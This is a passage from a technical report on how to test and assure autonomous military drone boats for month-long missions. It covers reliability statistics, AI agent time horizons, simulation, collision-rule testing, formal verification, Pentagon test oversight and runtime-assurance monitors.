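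Public accounts of naval voyages, such as those of Sea Hunter, Defiant and the T38, give distances or days at sea, but not the share of vessels that the software identified correctly in each kind of weather. The Mayflower's flawless sensing on its Atlantic crossing is encouraging, but nobody was trying to deceive that research ship. A more useful trial would test the same model on the same types of vessel with clean and dirty lenses, in calm and rough water, and publish the accuracy for each combination.

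### How software can detect unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that the platform can switch to a safe mode or request help. The simplest kind uses the classifier's confidence. A classifier gives each possible label a raw score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The detector flags an input when its highest percentage is too low.

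This method misses many unfamiliar objects because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a familiar tanker scores 8 for "tanker", 2 for "ferry" and 1 for "trawler". Softmax turns that into 99.7% confidence in "tanker". An unfamiliar vessel that matches every label less well might score 5, −1 and −2. The gaps are the same, so the confidence is again 99.7%. A detector that also uses the size of the raw scores could distinguish the two.

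Other detectors compare the model's internal representation of an image with those of the training images, and flag the image if the nearest ones are too far away. Engineers can also train several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This takes more computing power, and the models can still give the same wrong answer if they were trained on the same limited set of images.

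A detector of unfamiliar objects needs a threshold, and a long mission makes it harder to choose. Suppose a boat classifies 500 vessels a day for 30 days, and one in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar type. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the familiar ones will produce 12 correct warnings, three misses and about 150 false alarms. Five false alarms a day are manageable if people ashore can look at the images, but the boat will get little done if it abandons its task at each one. Raising the threshold would reduce the interruptions but increase the misses.

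Some shifts produce no unusual images. When the mix of traffic changes, each vessel still looks familiar. A warship well disguised as a fishing boat fools both the detector and the classifier. The detector can also miss slow fouling of a lens if it keeps updating its baseline from recent images, because each day's images differ only slightly from the last. Comparing new images with a fixed set from the start of the mission would catch the fouling, but it would also raise more flags as the season changed.

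### The half-life of an AI agent

Researchers have measured how success falls as tasks get longer for one kind of software, agents built on large language models. In such an agent, a language model chooses a step, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and chooses the next. An agent could in principle plan a patrol or diagnose an engine fault, though public descriptions of the vessels above don't mention one doing so.

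The standard measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR warns that this is not the time an agent can act alone. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

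Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's results. The agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its success declines like a radioactive material:

P = 2^(−t/T50)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time and T50 is the 50% horizon. This is the same curve as for machinery with a constant failure rate, but written with the half-life instead of the mean. Ord suggests that success follows this curve because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and agents are not very good at recovering when one fails.

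To find the longest task that an agent will complete 99% of the time, set P to 0.99 and solve for t:

t = T50 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 × T50

An agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, therefore has a 99% horizon of about 17 minutes. Under this model, even though the agent can do half of all 20-hour tasks, someone would need to check its work about every quarter of an hour to maintain 99% reliability.

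### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data and found a declining failure rate (k below 1) for every AI model tested. For humans, k was lower, at 0.37. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical k for AI agents at about 0.6.

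A declining failure rate helps on long tasks. With a 50% horizon of 20 hours, an agent's chance of completing a 40-hour task rises from 25% to 35%. But more of the failures then come early, which hurts on short tasks:

| Required success rate | Longest task with a constant failure rate | Longest task with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 80% | 6.4 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours | 52 minutes |
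| 99% | 17 minutes | 1 minute |

The Weibull curve isn't clearly right either. Hamilton found that it fitted seven language models better than METR's logistic curve did, and seven others worse. The two curves give similar horizons near 50% reliability, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic one. Hamilton estimates that determining which curve fits better would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's suite had 228. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

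The apparent decline may also come partly from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in 2025. The agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, which leaves the easy ones, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate for each task is constant. In METR's data, GPT-5, a 2025 model, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours (close to the model's 50% horizon) and always failed another third. If a mission depends on a task that the agent always fails, sending more boats with the same agent won't help.

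Task length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks become hardly any more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The 17-minute figure falls within that range, so it is better treated as a sign that high reliability requires much shorter tasks, and not as a safe operating limit.

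### What the 2026 studies add

Time horizons have grown fast. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes with a constant failure rate and two minutes with k at 0.6. If the doubling continued and the curves kept their shape, the 99% horizon would reach 24 hours of human work in about 19 months on the first assumption and 34 months on the second. Today's short horizons are therefore a poor basis for a permanent rule about what agents can do.

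The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The uncertainty is partly due to a shortage of long tasks with measured human times. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

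Agents also do worse on work that a computer cannot score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with records of work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation is uncertain, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. Deciding whether a group of trawlers is fishing or scouting for an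 enemy fleet looks more like the work in these studies than like a coding problem with an automatic test.

All of these studies measure software and office tasks, not platforms. A boat that holds its course for 20 hours has not completed a 20-hour task in METR's sense, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a patrol is similarly repetitive. Suppose a boat meets 20 vessels a day for 30 days and has an independent 99.9% chance of handling each encounter safely. Its chance of handling all 600 safely is 55%. To raise that to 99%, it would have to fail in no more than about one in 60,000 encounters. A longer time horizon doesn't show that a system is this reliable, though the ability to recover from errors would help with both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the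 growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use.

### The 2025 drone-boat trials off California

The best-known recent failures of US Navy drone boats happened during short tests with people nearby. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea Technologies built one of the boats, and Saronic built the other.

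Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The account is credible but incomplete, since the source was anonymous and the Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and the pause does not prove that its software caused either accident.

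Both accidents happened without weeks of accumulated error or an unfamiliar ocean. If the anonymous account is right, part of the problem was the connection between programs, which can each work correctly alone and still misread a message from the other. Such faults are more likely to appear on longer missions, because the programs exchange more messages and encounter more unusual combinations of events. Longer missions also lack the nearby help available off California, where people were close enough to start a repair and pull a captain out of the water.

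## How much testing can show about long missions

The most direct way to learn whether a vessel can run alone for a month is to send it on many month-long missions and count the failures. This works for faults that end one mission in ten, but nobody has enough vessels or years to measure faults that appear once in thousands of missions. For those, engineers have to add evidence from simulation, mathematical proof and service records.

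### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose a vessel completes n missions in a row without a failure. If its true success rate is R, the chance of such a run is R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. Testers usually want 95% confidence, which means ruling out any success rate that would produce so good a record less than 5% of the time. Setting R^n equal to 0.05 gives the number of clean missions they need:

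n = ln(0.05)/ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90% success rate the answer is 28.4, so the vessel needs 29 clean missions. If each lasts 30 days, that takes 2.4 platform-years, a platform-year being one platform running for one year.

| Success rate to show | Clean 30-day missions needed | Platform-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 29 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 299 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 246 |
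| 99.99% | 29,956 | 2,460 |

The last row applies if commanders will accept an unintended engagement (force used against people or objects that nobody meant to target) in at most one mission in 10,000, and no navy can run that test at sea.

One successful mission supports only a success rate above 5% (n = 1 in the formula), and the same is true of a single 720-hour engine run. Leidos's 14,000 hours of autonomous operation equal about 19 missions of 30 days. Even if one unchanged vessel had run all those hours without a failure, they would support only a success rate above about 86%.

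The test is also hard to pass. A vessel with a true success rate of 90% has only a 5% chance of completing 29 missions without a failure, and one with a true rate of 99% has a 75% chance. If testers allow one failure, they need 46 missions to support the same claim. The calculation works for any pattern of wear or early faults, as long as every test lasts the full 30 days under conditions similar to those of real missions.

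### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Civil aviation encountered this problem first. In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait, on average, 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

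To have a 90% chance of completing a 30-day mission, a military vessel must average no more than one failure in about 6,800 hours, which an extensive test program could demonstrate. Limiting unintended engagements to one in 10,000 such missions means allowing no more than one in 7.2 million hours. That is close to the rate of one in 10 million hours at which Butler and Finelli begin to call a system "ultrareliable". Their argument therefore matters much more for the decision to use force than for completing the mission.

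Fixing bugs as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the frequent ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give data from tests of a command-and-control system. By the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times, so each gain in reliability required more testing than the last. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

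Separate teams can also write the same program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, the vote would almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Voting still helps, but testers can't multiply the versions' failure rates to claim a tiny combined risk.

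Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this pessimism should go. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argued that engineers can put a useful number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set any universal numerical limit. What engineers can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

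### What earlier evidence can add

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know how a sister ship performed or how well the same company's earlier software worked. Bayesian statistics gives them a way to combine such knowledge with new test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge and a system with a constant failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple formula:

P = t₀/(t₀ + t)

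Here t₀ is the time the system has already run without failing, and P is the chance of it running for a further time t without failing. A vessel that has just finished 30 clean days has an even chance of finishing another 30. After nine clean months, its chance of finishing another 30 days is 90%. The zero-failure calculation gave a longer test time, 29 months, because it requires 95% confidence that the vessel's success rate is above a given level, whereas P is a single best estimate.

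In the simplest case, earlier evidence counts as extra running time without failure. Suppose a sister ship's record is worth 60 failure-free months. A 99% chance of finishing the next 30-day mission requires 99 such months in total, so the new vessel needs only 39 of its own. A 99.99% chance requires 9,999, so the new vessel would still need 9,939. Anyone who claims a one-in-10,000 risk after a few years of trials must therefore have believed the risk was close to that before the trials began.

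A good development method is not enough to justify that belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all ten of its earlier uses, the same kind of calculation gives it about a 92% chance (11 in 12) of succeeding next time. Even that figure assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of how alike two programs are. Strigini (2025) observed in a workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents often turn out to be wrong.

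### Simulation

Simulation can provide enough encounters to test for rare mistakes, which sea trials can't. The boat that meets 20 vessels a day has 600 encounters in a 30-day mission. To keep unintended engagements to one mission in 10,000, it must make no more than one in 6 million encounters. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 18 million encounters without one. At one simulated encounter per second, a single computer would need 208 days, and a hundred computers would need about two.

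This speed is possible because the boat makes few decisions compared with an aircraft's flight controls. In Butler and Finelli's example, a controller that takes ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that takes one a day needs 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that slower systems usually do more computing for each input, and that someone must also check whether each answer is right.

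The main doubt is then whether the simulator is correct. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that confidence now depended on the software that supplies the inputs and the rules that score the results. If a simulator draws spray on a camera lens incorrectly, every one of 18 million encounters will repeat the mistake.

Engineers can check a simulator by running the same encounters at sea, but 300 encounters without an error confirm a success rate of only about 99%, which is far too low to confirm a prediction of one error in 6 million. They can learn more by comparing things that happen in every encounter, such as the distance at which the boat detects a ship and how quickly it turns. If the simulated and real results match in calm seas, in storms and at night, engineers have good reason to trust the simulator in those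 conditions, but whether to rely on its predictions for other conditions remains a judgment.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, says a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because it could present realistic scenarios with dense threats. Simulating a month-long patrol is harder than simulating a single flight because the simulator has to reproduce salt on the sensors, navigation drift and software that has been running for weeks. Butler and Finelli point out that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers must put the system into the states it would reach at each stage and test it there. Testing a freshly started computer, even in eighteen million encounters, provides little evidence of how it will perform on day 29.

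### Accelerated ageing and parallel tests

Heat speeds up many of the chemical reactions that damage electronics, so a month in an oven can stand in for years of use. Engineers often estimate the speed-up with the Arrhenius equation:

speed-up = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to start the reaction. Suppose a part normally runs at 40°C and the oven is at 85°C. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, one month in the oven equals about 26 months of use. If E is really 0.5, it equals only about ten months. The method also covers only damage that heat accelerates, so it won't show whether seaweed will block a cooling intake. Extreme heat can also cause failures that would never happen in service.

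Software testing has no equivalent of the oven that ages hardware faster. Specific combinations of events cause software failures, and Littlewood and Strigini emphasize that engineers can't bring them on by raising some general level of stress. For faults they already suspect, however, engineers can shorten the wait. A millisecond counter that overflows after 49.7 days will overflow within a minute if testers start it just below its limit. The same method would have exposed the Patriot's clock error in an afternoon, but only if testers had thought to look for it.

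Testing many platforms at once is a better way to save time, as long as each one runs for the whole mission. A navy with 29 boats can complete 29 missions of 30 days in a month. Running 870 boats for one day each gives the same total running time, but it can't replace the full missions because it can miss failures caused by wear. For example, suppose a type of machine fails mainly from wear and lasts 1,000 hours on average (a Weibull distribution with a shape of 3). If 870 new machines each run for a day, there is a 99% chance that none will fail, but 23% of them would fail if they ran for 30 days.

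Parallel tests also share conditions. Twenty-nine boats that sail together in a calm June all experience the same month's weather. Spreading the tests over different seas and seasons makes the results more informative but the program slower. Cost also limits how many vessels can be tested at once. A fleet of small solar boats is affordable, but the US Navy has only two vessels of the Sea Hunter type, which would need about 15 months of continuous sailing to complete 29 missions between them.

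### Testing compliance with the collision rules

Testers can list difficult situations and create each one on purpose instead of waiting for them to arise. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, suit this approach because they tell vessels what to do in common encounters. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must give way and should avoid passing in front. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it is passing.

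Suppose a drone boat and a freighter are each two nautical miles from the point where their paths cross at right angles, both traveling at 12 knots. If neither acts, they will collide in ten minutes. The freighter is to starboard, so the boat has to give way. If the boat immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard, it will pass about 0.7 nautical miles behind the freighter. If it makes the same turn five minutes later, it will pass less than 0.4 nautical miles behind. Testers who require at least half a nautical mile of clearance would accept the first turn and reject the second, though neither ends in a collision.

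In a second scenario, the freighter approaches from the boat's port (left) side. The freighter should give way, and the boat must at first hold its course and speed so that the freighter's crew can predict its movements. If the freighter does nothing, the boat may act, and it must act once the freighter can no longer prevent a collision alone. A boat that dodges every ship early would do well in the first scenario but break the rules in this one, and a test that only counted collisions would miss the fault.

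Setting pass marks requires judgment because the rules use phrases such as "ample time" and "good seamanship" without giving numbers. A passing distance of half a nautical mile may be generous in a harbor but too close in the open ocean. Testers should set the limits with experienced mariners before the trial, so that nobody can choose them afterward to fit the boat's results.

The number of scenarios grows quickly. Five encounter types, five kinds of other vessel, four speeds and three ways the other vessel might behave make 300 combinations. Three levels of visibility and three sea states raise that to 2,700. With two other vessels nearby there are about 400,000, and with three about 41 million.

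Combinatorial testing requires fewer tests because it covers every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. For the 2,700 single-vessel scenarios, 25 well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair. They would include a fishing boat in fog and a fishing boat that turns the wrong way, but perhaps not a fishing boat that turns the wrong way in fog, so they can miss a failure that needs all three conditions. Testers can add three-way combinations for the most dangerous conditions and run most of them in simulation.

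Even a perfect score on all 2,700 scenarios doesn't give a failure rate for a patrol. To estimate that rate, testers need to know how often each scenario occurs in the patrol area and account for situations that nobody listed. A voyage like the T38's eight days off California can help reveal those situations, because the boat meets whatever traffic is there. For long missions, testers should also repeat the scenarios after weeks at sea, with dirty cameras and computers that haven't been restarted.

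### Formal verification of decisions

Testing samples what a program does, while formal verification tries to prove something about everything it can do. One method, model checking, uses software to search every possible path through a model or program for violations of a stated rule. Searching a model of a whole vessel and the sea around it this way is impractical, so engineers usually isolate the part that makes high-level decisions.

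In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) applied model checking to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and a car's cruise control. Each system had a decision-making program with explicit beliefs and goals, separate from the controls that moved the machine. The model checker fed this program every possible combination of incoming information and tested whether the program would ever choose an action that was unsafe according to its beliefs.

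The proof covers "all future moments", so it applies to day 90 of a mission as much as to day 1, provided the program runs as the model assumes. No amount of time at sea gives the same assurance. An engineer could prove, for example, that the decision program never orders a weapon to fire when its data place the vessel outside its permitted area.

But that belief can be wrong. If an unmeasured current has carried the vessel 20 miles off its estimated position, it can fire from outside the area without contradicting the proof. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not their effects in the real world. Learned perception is usually the weak point. Vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters with no simple meaning, and engineers can't easily write a formal rule for what a trawler looks like.

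Proofs can also contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system, which may not match the real one. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that proof tools had improved but nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Such data would help engineers decide how much sea testing a proof can replace. For now, proofs are most useful for ruling out classes of bad decisions, which leaves more test time for sensors and machinery.

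### Staged release

Testing before service can't settle whether a platform is reliable enough for long missions, so commanders can start with missions where a failure would do little harm and extend them as evidence accumulates. A vessel might begin unarmed and close to port, then sail for a week with an escort, and only later spend a month alone. Littlewood and Strigini support looser requirements early in a system's life, as long as officials present this as a decision about acceptable risk and don't claim more than the technical evidence shows.

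A formula that assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate can guide how quickly missions lengthen. For a 90% chance of success, the next mission should last no more than a ninth of the running time so far without failure. After 90 days without failure, the next mission could last ten days. A 30-day mission would first need 270 such days, which ten vessels could accumulate in 27 days if the failure rate were constant. Wear makes that assumption unsafe, so some vessels should always have much more running time than the others and operate near help, so that failures from aging appear there first.

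Service records are more realistic than trials, but they can overstate reliability. Commanders may give a new vessel the easy jobs, and peacetime patrols include no enemy trying to fool its sensors. The rarest failures may not appear in the records, so operators should also record near misses, such as a wrong target classification that a person caught in time. Near misses are far more common than unintended engagements and can reveal the same weaknesses.

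### What survives a software update

Every software update changes the system that was tested. A fix may remove one fault and add a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit on the damage a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time.

If software is updated often, no version may be in use long enough to show that it is reliable on long missions. Suppose a navy keeps ten vessels constantly at sea and updates their software every month. Each version completes at most ten 30-day missions. Even if all ten are clean, they show only that the success rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take about three months of clean missions without an update.

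Some earlier evidence still applies after a software change. A change to the route planner doesn't invalidate what engineers know about bearings and fuel pumps. If the designers kept programs on separate computers, or used hardware to keep them out of each other's memory, much of the evidence about the unchanged programs remains valid too. Testers can rerun simulated scenarios overnight and repeat a model checker's proof on the new code. Retraining a learned model is more disruptive because it can change the model's response to any image, including ones it used to classify correctly.

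A few successful missions after an update are strong evidence against a large fault but weak evidence against a subtle one. Suppose the old version succeeded in 99% of missions, and there is a 10% chance that the update added a fault that cuts this to 50%. After five successful missions, the chance that the fault is present falls to 0.4%. If the possible fault would cut the success rate only to 95%, the same five successes lower its probability from 10% to 8%.

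Navies still need to update their software. Corrected software for the Patriot battery at Dhahran arrived a day too late. A sensible policy is to fix dangerous faults at once, group minor changes into less frequent releases, and send each release first to vessels on short missions. Commanders also need to know how many hours the current version has run, because a fleet's total hours can make a week-old program look well tested.

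### Current US test guidance

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts much of this argument. It concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and small changes in input can matter. It also warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalize from a particular test. It recommends involving testers early, writing testable requirements, and using formal methods alongside physical trials.

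Operational testing checks whether troops can use a system successfully in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for this testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, with examples both like and unlike the training data. This helps prevent a model from passing because it was trained on the test data, and it gives some evidence about distribution shift. Testers must also test the model as it changes and continue after the system enters service. The manual notes that training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, which is a good reason to test each one separately.

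The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the grounds that test procedures for them are not yet mature. This is a serious gap for long missions, because reinforcement learning is a natural way to train a boat to make a long series of choices, and a language model that plans a patrol would be generative AI. Both technologies have advanced a great deal since the manual took effect in December 2024.

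The National Academies had already argued in a 2023 study of AI testing in the US Air Force that evaluation must continue after fielding, because models, data and threats keep changing. Continued evaluation takes more testers than a single trial before purchase.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon has instead cut the office that oversees operational testing, known as DOT&E. The military services run most of the tests, while DOT&E reviews their plans, assesses the results and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 civilian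 posts, 106 of them filled. Hegseth said the reorganization would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) |
| Naval warfare posts | 15 (May 2025) | 6 (June 2025), 8 (January 2026) |
| Programs overseen | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Annual budget | $348.7 million (fiscal 2025) | $336.1 million (fiscal 2026), $112.4 million (requested for fiscal 2027) |

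The office now has almost six programs for each civilian post, up from about two. The program and naval figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and the budget figures come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published by the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name).

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They have an interest in saying so, but the workload figures support their account. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Losing access is especially harmful for long-duration platforms, whose reliability has to be shown by combining small amounts of evidence from many trials.

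Outsiders also have less information about testing now. In an August letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the congressional armed services committees wrote that the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the DOT&E website. The letter also cites a GAO finding that DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on a faster acquisition route. The signers asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

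Congress may give the smaller office more to do. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a draft defense bill would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, the kind of record required for staged release. Congress had not passed the bill when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 defense budget. If the bill passes, the office will need far more than the $112 million requested to do the job well.

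## Monitors and fallback behaviour during the mission

Testing can't rule out every rare, dangerous decision by a complex program, so engineers also limit the harm a bad decision can do. In runtime assurance, an independent monitor checks the complex controller during the mission, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a safety limit is near. Platforms also need fallback behaviour for when they lose contact, detect a fault or leave their approved conditions. A fallback on a test flight may only have to last until a safety pilot takes over, but a vessel that makes contact once a day may have to rely on its fallback for days.

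### How runtime assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide a control system into a part that pursues the mission and a part that only enforces limits. Control passes between them in four steps:

1. The complex controller, which may be a learned model that nobody can fully verify, proposes an action such as a new course.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the platform, and whether the simple controller could still keep it within limits from there.
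3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged. If not, a switch hands over to the simple controller.
4. The complex controller regains control once stated conditions hold.

The monitor has to act well before the platform reaches a limit. If a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the platform in states from which the simple controller can still prevent a violation.

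Engineers call this design, which switches abruptly between two controllers, the Simplex architecture. Other designs adjust the proposed action just enough to make it safe, which gives smoother control but requires more computation.

### Stopping at the edge of a permitted area

Suppose a drone boat is heading straight for the boundary of its permitted area at 12 knots, and its simple controller responds by reversing the engines until the boat stops. The monitor has to switch when the distance to the boundary falls to

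d = vt + v²/(2a) + c(t + v/a) + e

Here v is the boat's speed through the water, t is the delay before the engines respond, a is the braking deceleration, c is the speed of any current toward the boundary, and e is the possible error in the boat's position. The boat travels vt before it starts to slow and v²/(2a) while braking, and the current adds the rest of the distance it travels.

With a 20-second delay, a deceleration of 0.05 meters per second squared, a half-knot current and a position error of 50 meters, the switching distance is about 590 meters.

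| Situation | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| 6 knots | 230 m |
| 12 knots | 590 m |
| 24 knots | 1,890 m |
| 12 knots with half the braking force | 1,000 m |

If the boat stops 50 meters from the boundary, the current will carry it across in just over three minutes, so the simple controller must also turn the boat around and steer it inward.

Hobbs and colleagues want a recovery to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. A car can do this by parking, and a spacecraft by coasting in an orbit that needs no thrust. A boat in open water has no real equivalent, because it drifts when it stops and burns fuel when it circles. Its safe states last for hours or days, which is enough for a short trial but may not be for a month alone at sea.

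If the complex controller regains control as soon as the boat is 591 meters from the boundary, it may steer the boat straight back out, and repeated switching between the two controllers will wear out the steering gear. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the boat to be, say, two nautical miles inside the boundary before the complex controller takes over again, or by requiring a human to approve the switch.

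### The aviation standard

ASTM International first published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in drones, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe.

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the draft of that edition, explains that the monitor, switch and simple controller need the same level of assurance that the complex controller's job would normally require. For every condition in which the complex controller will operate, designers also need a monitor that can detect misbehavior and a recovery that keeps the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation in that condition.

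Operators can rule out certain weather conditions more easily for aircraft than for ships. They can keep a drone on the ground during a storm, but a vessel in mid-ocean has to ride it out. If engineers have verified the vessel's simple controller only in moderate seas, the vessel isn't ready for a month-long patrol.

The standard also aims to let developers upgrade the complex controller after certification with few changes to the certification. This would help navies that update software often, because the evidence for an unchanged monitor would remain valid. Navies would still have to test whether the new version can do its job without constantly triggering the monitor.

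One example in the standard is a German Aerospace Center study of a cargo drone with a geofence, a virtual boundary. If the drone crosses it, the safety system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. That is reasonable over empty land, but a large ship cannot end its voyage as quickly and harmlessly.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose a boat can avoid a freighter only by leaving its permitted area. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first will avoid the freighter and leave the area. Hobbs and colleagues note that a system designed to consider all its limits together can find better maneuvers, but it costs much more and takes longer to build. If leaving the area would take the boat into another country's waters, commanders should decide before departure which limit takes priority.

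### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies runtime assurance to this problem, with the pilot as the complex controller. The software continuously predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path comes too close to the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

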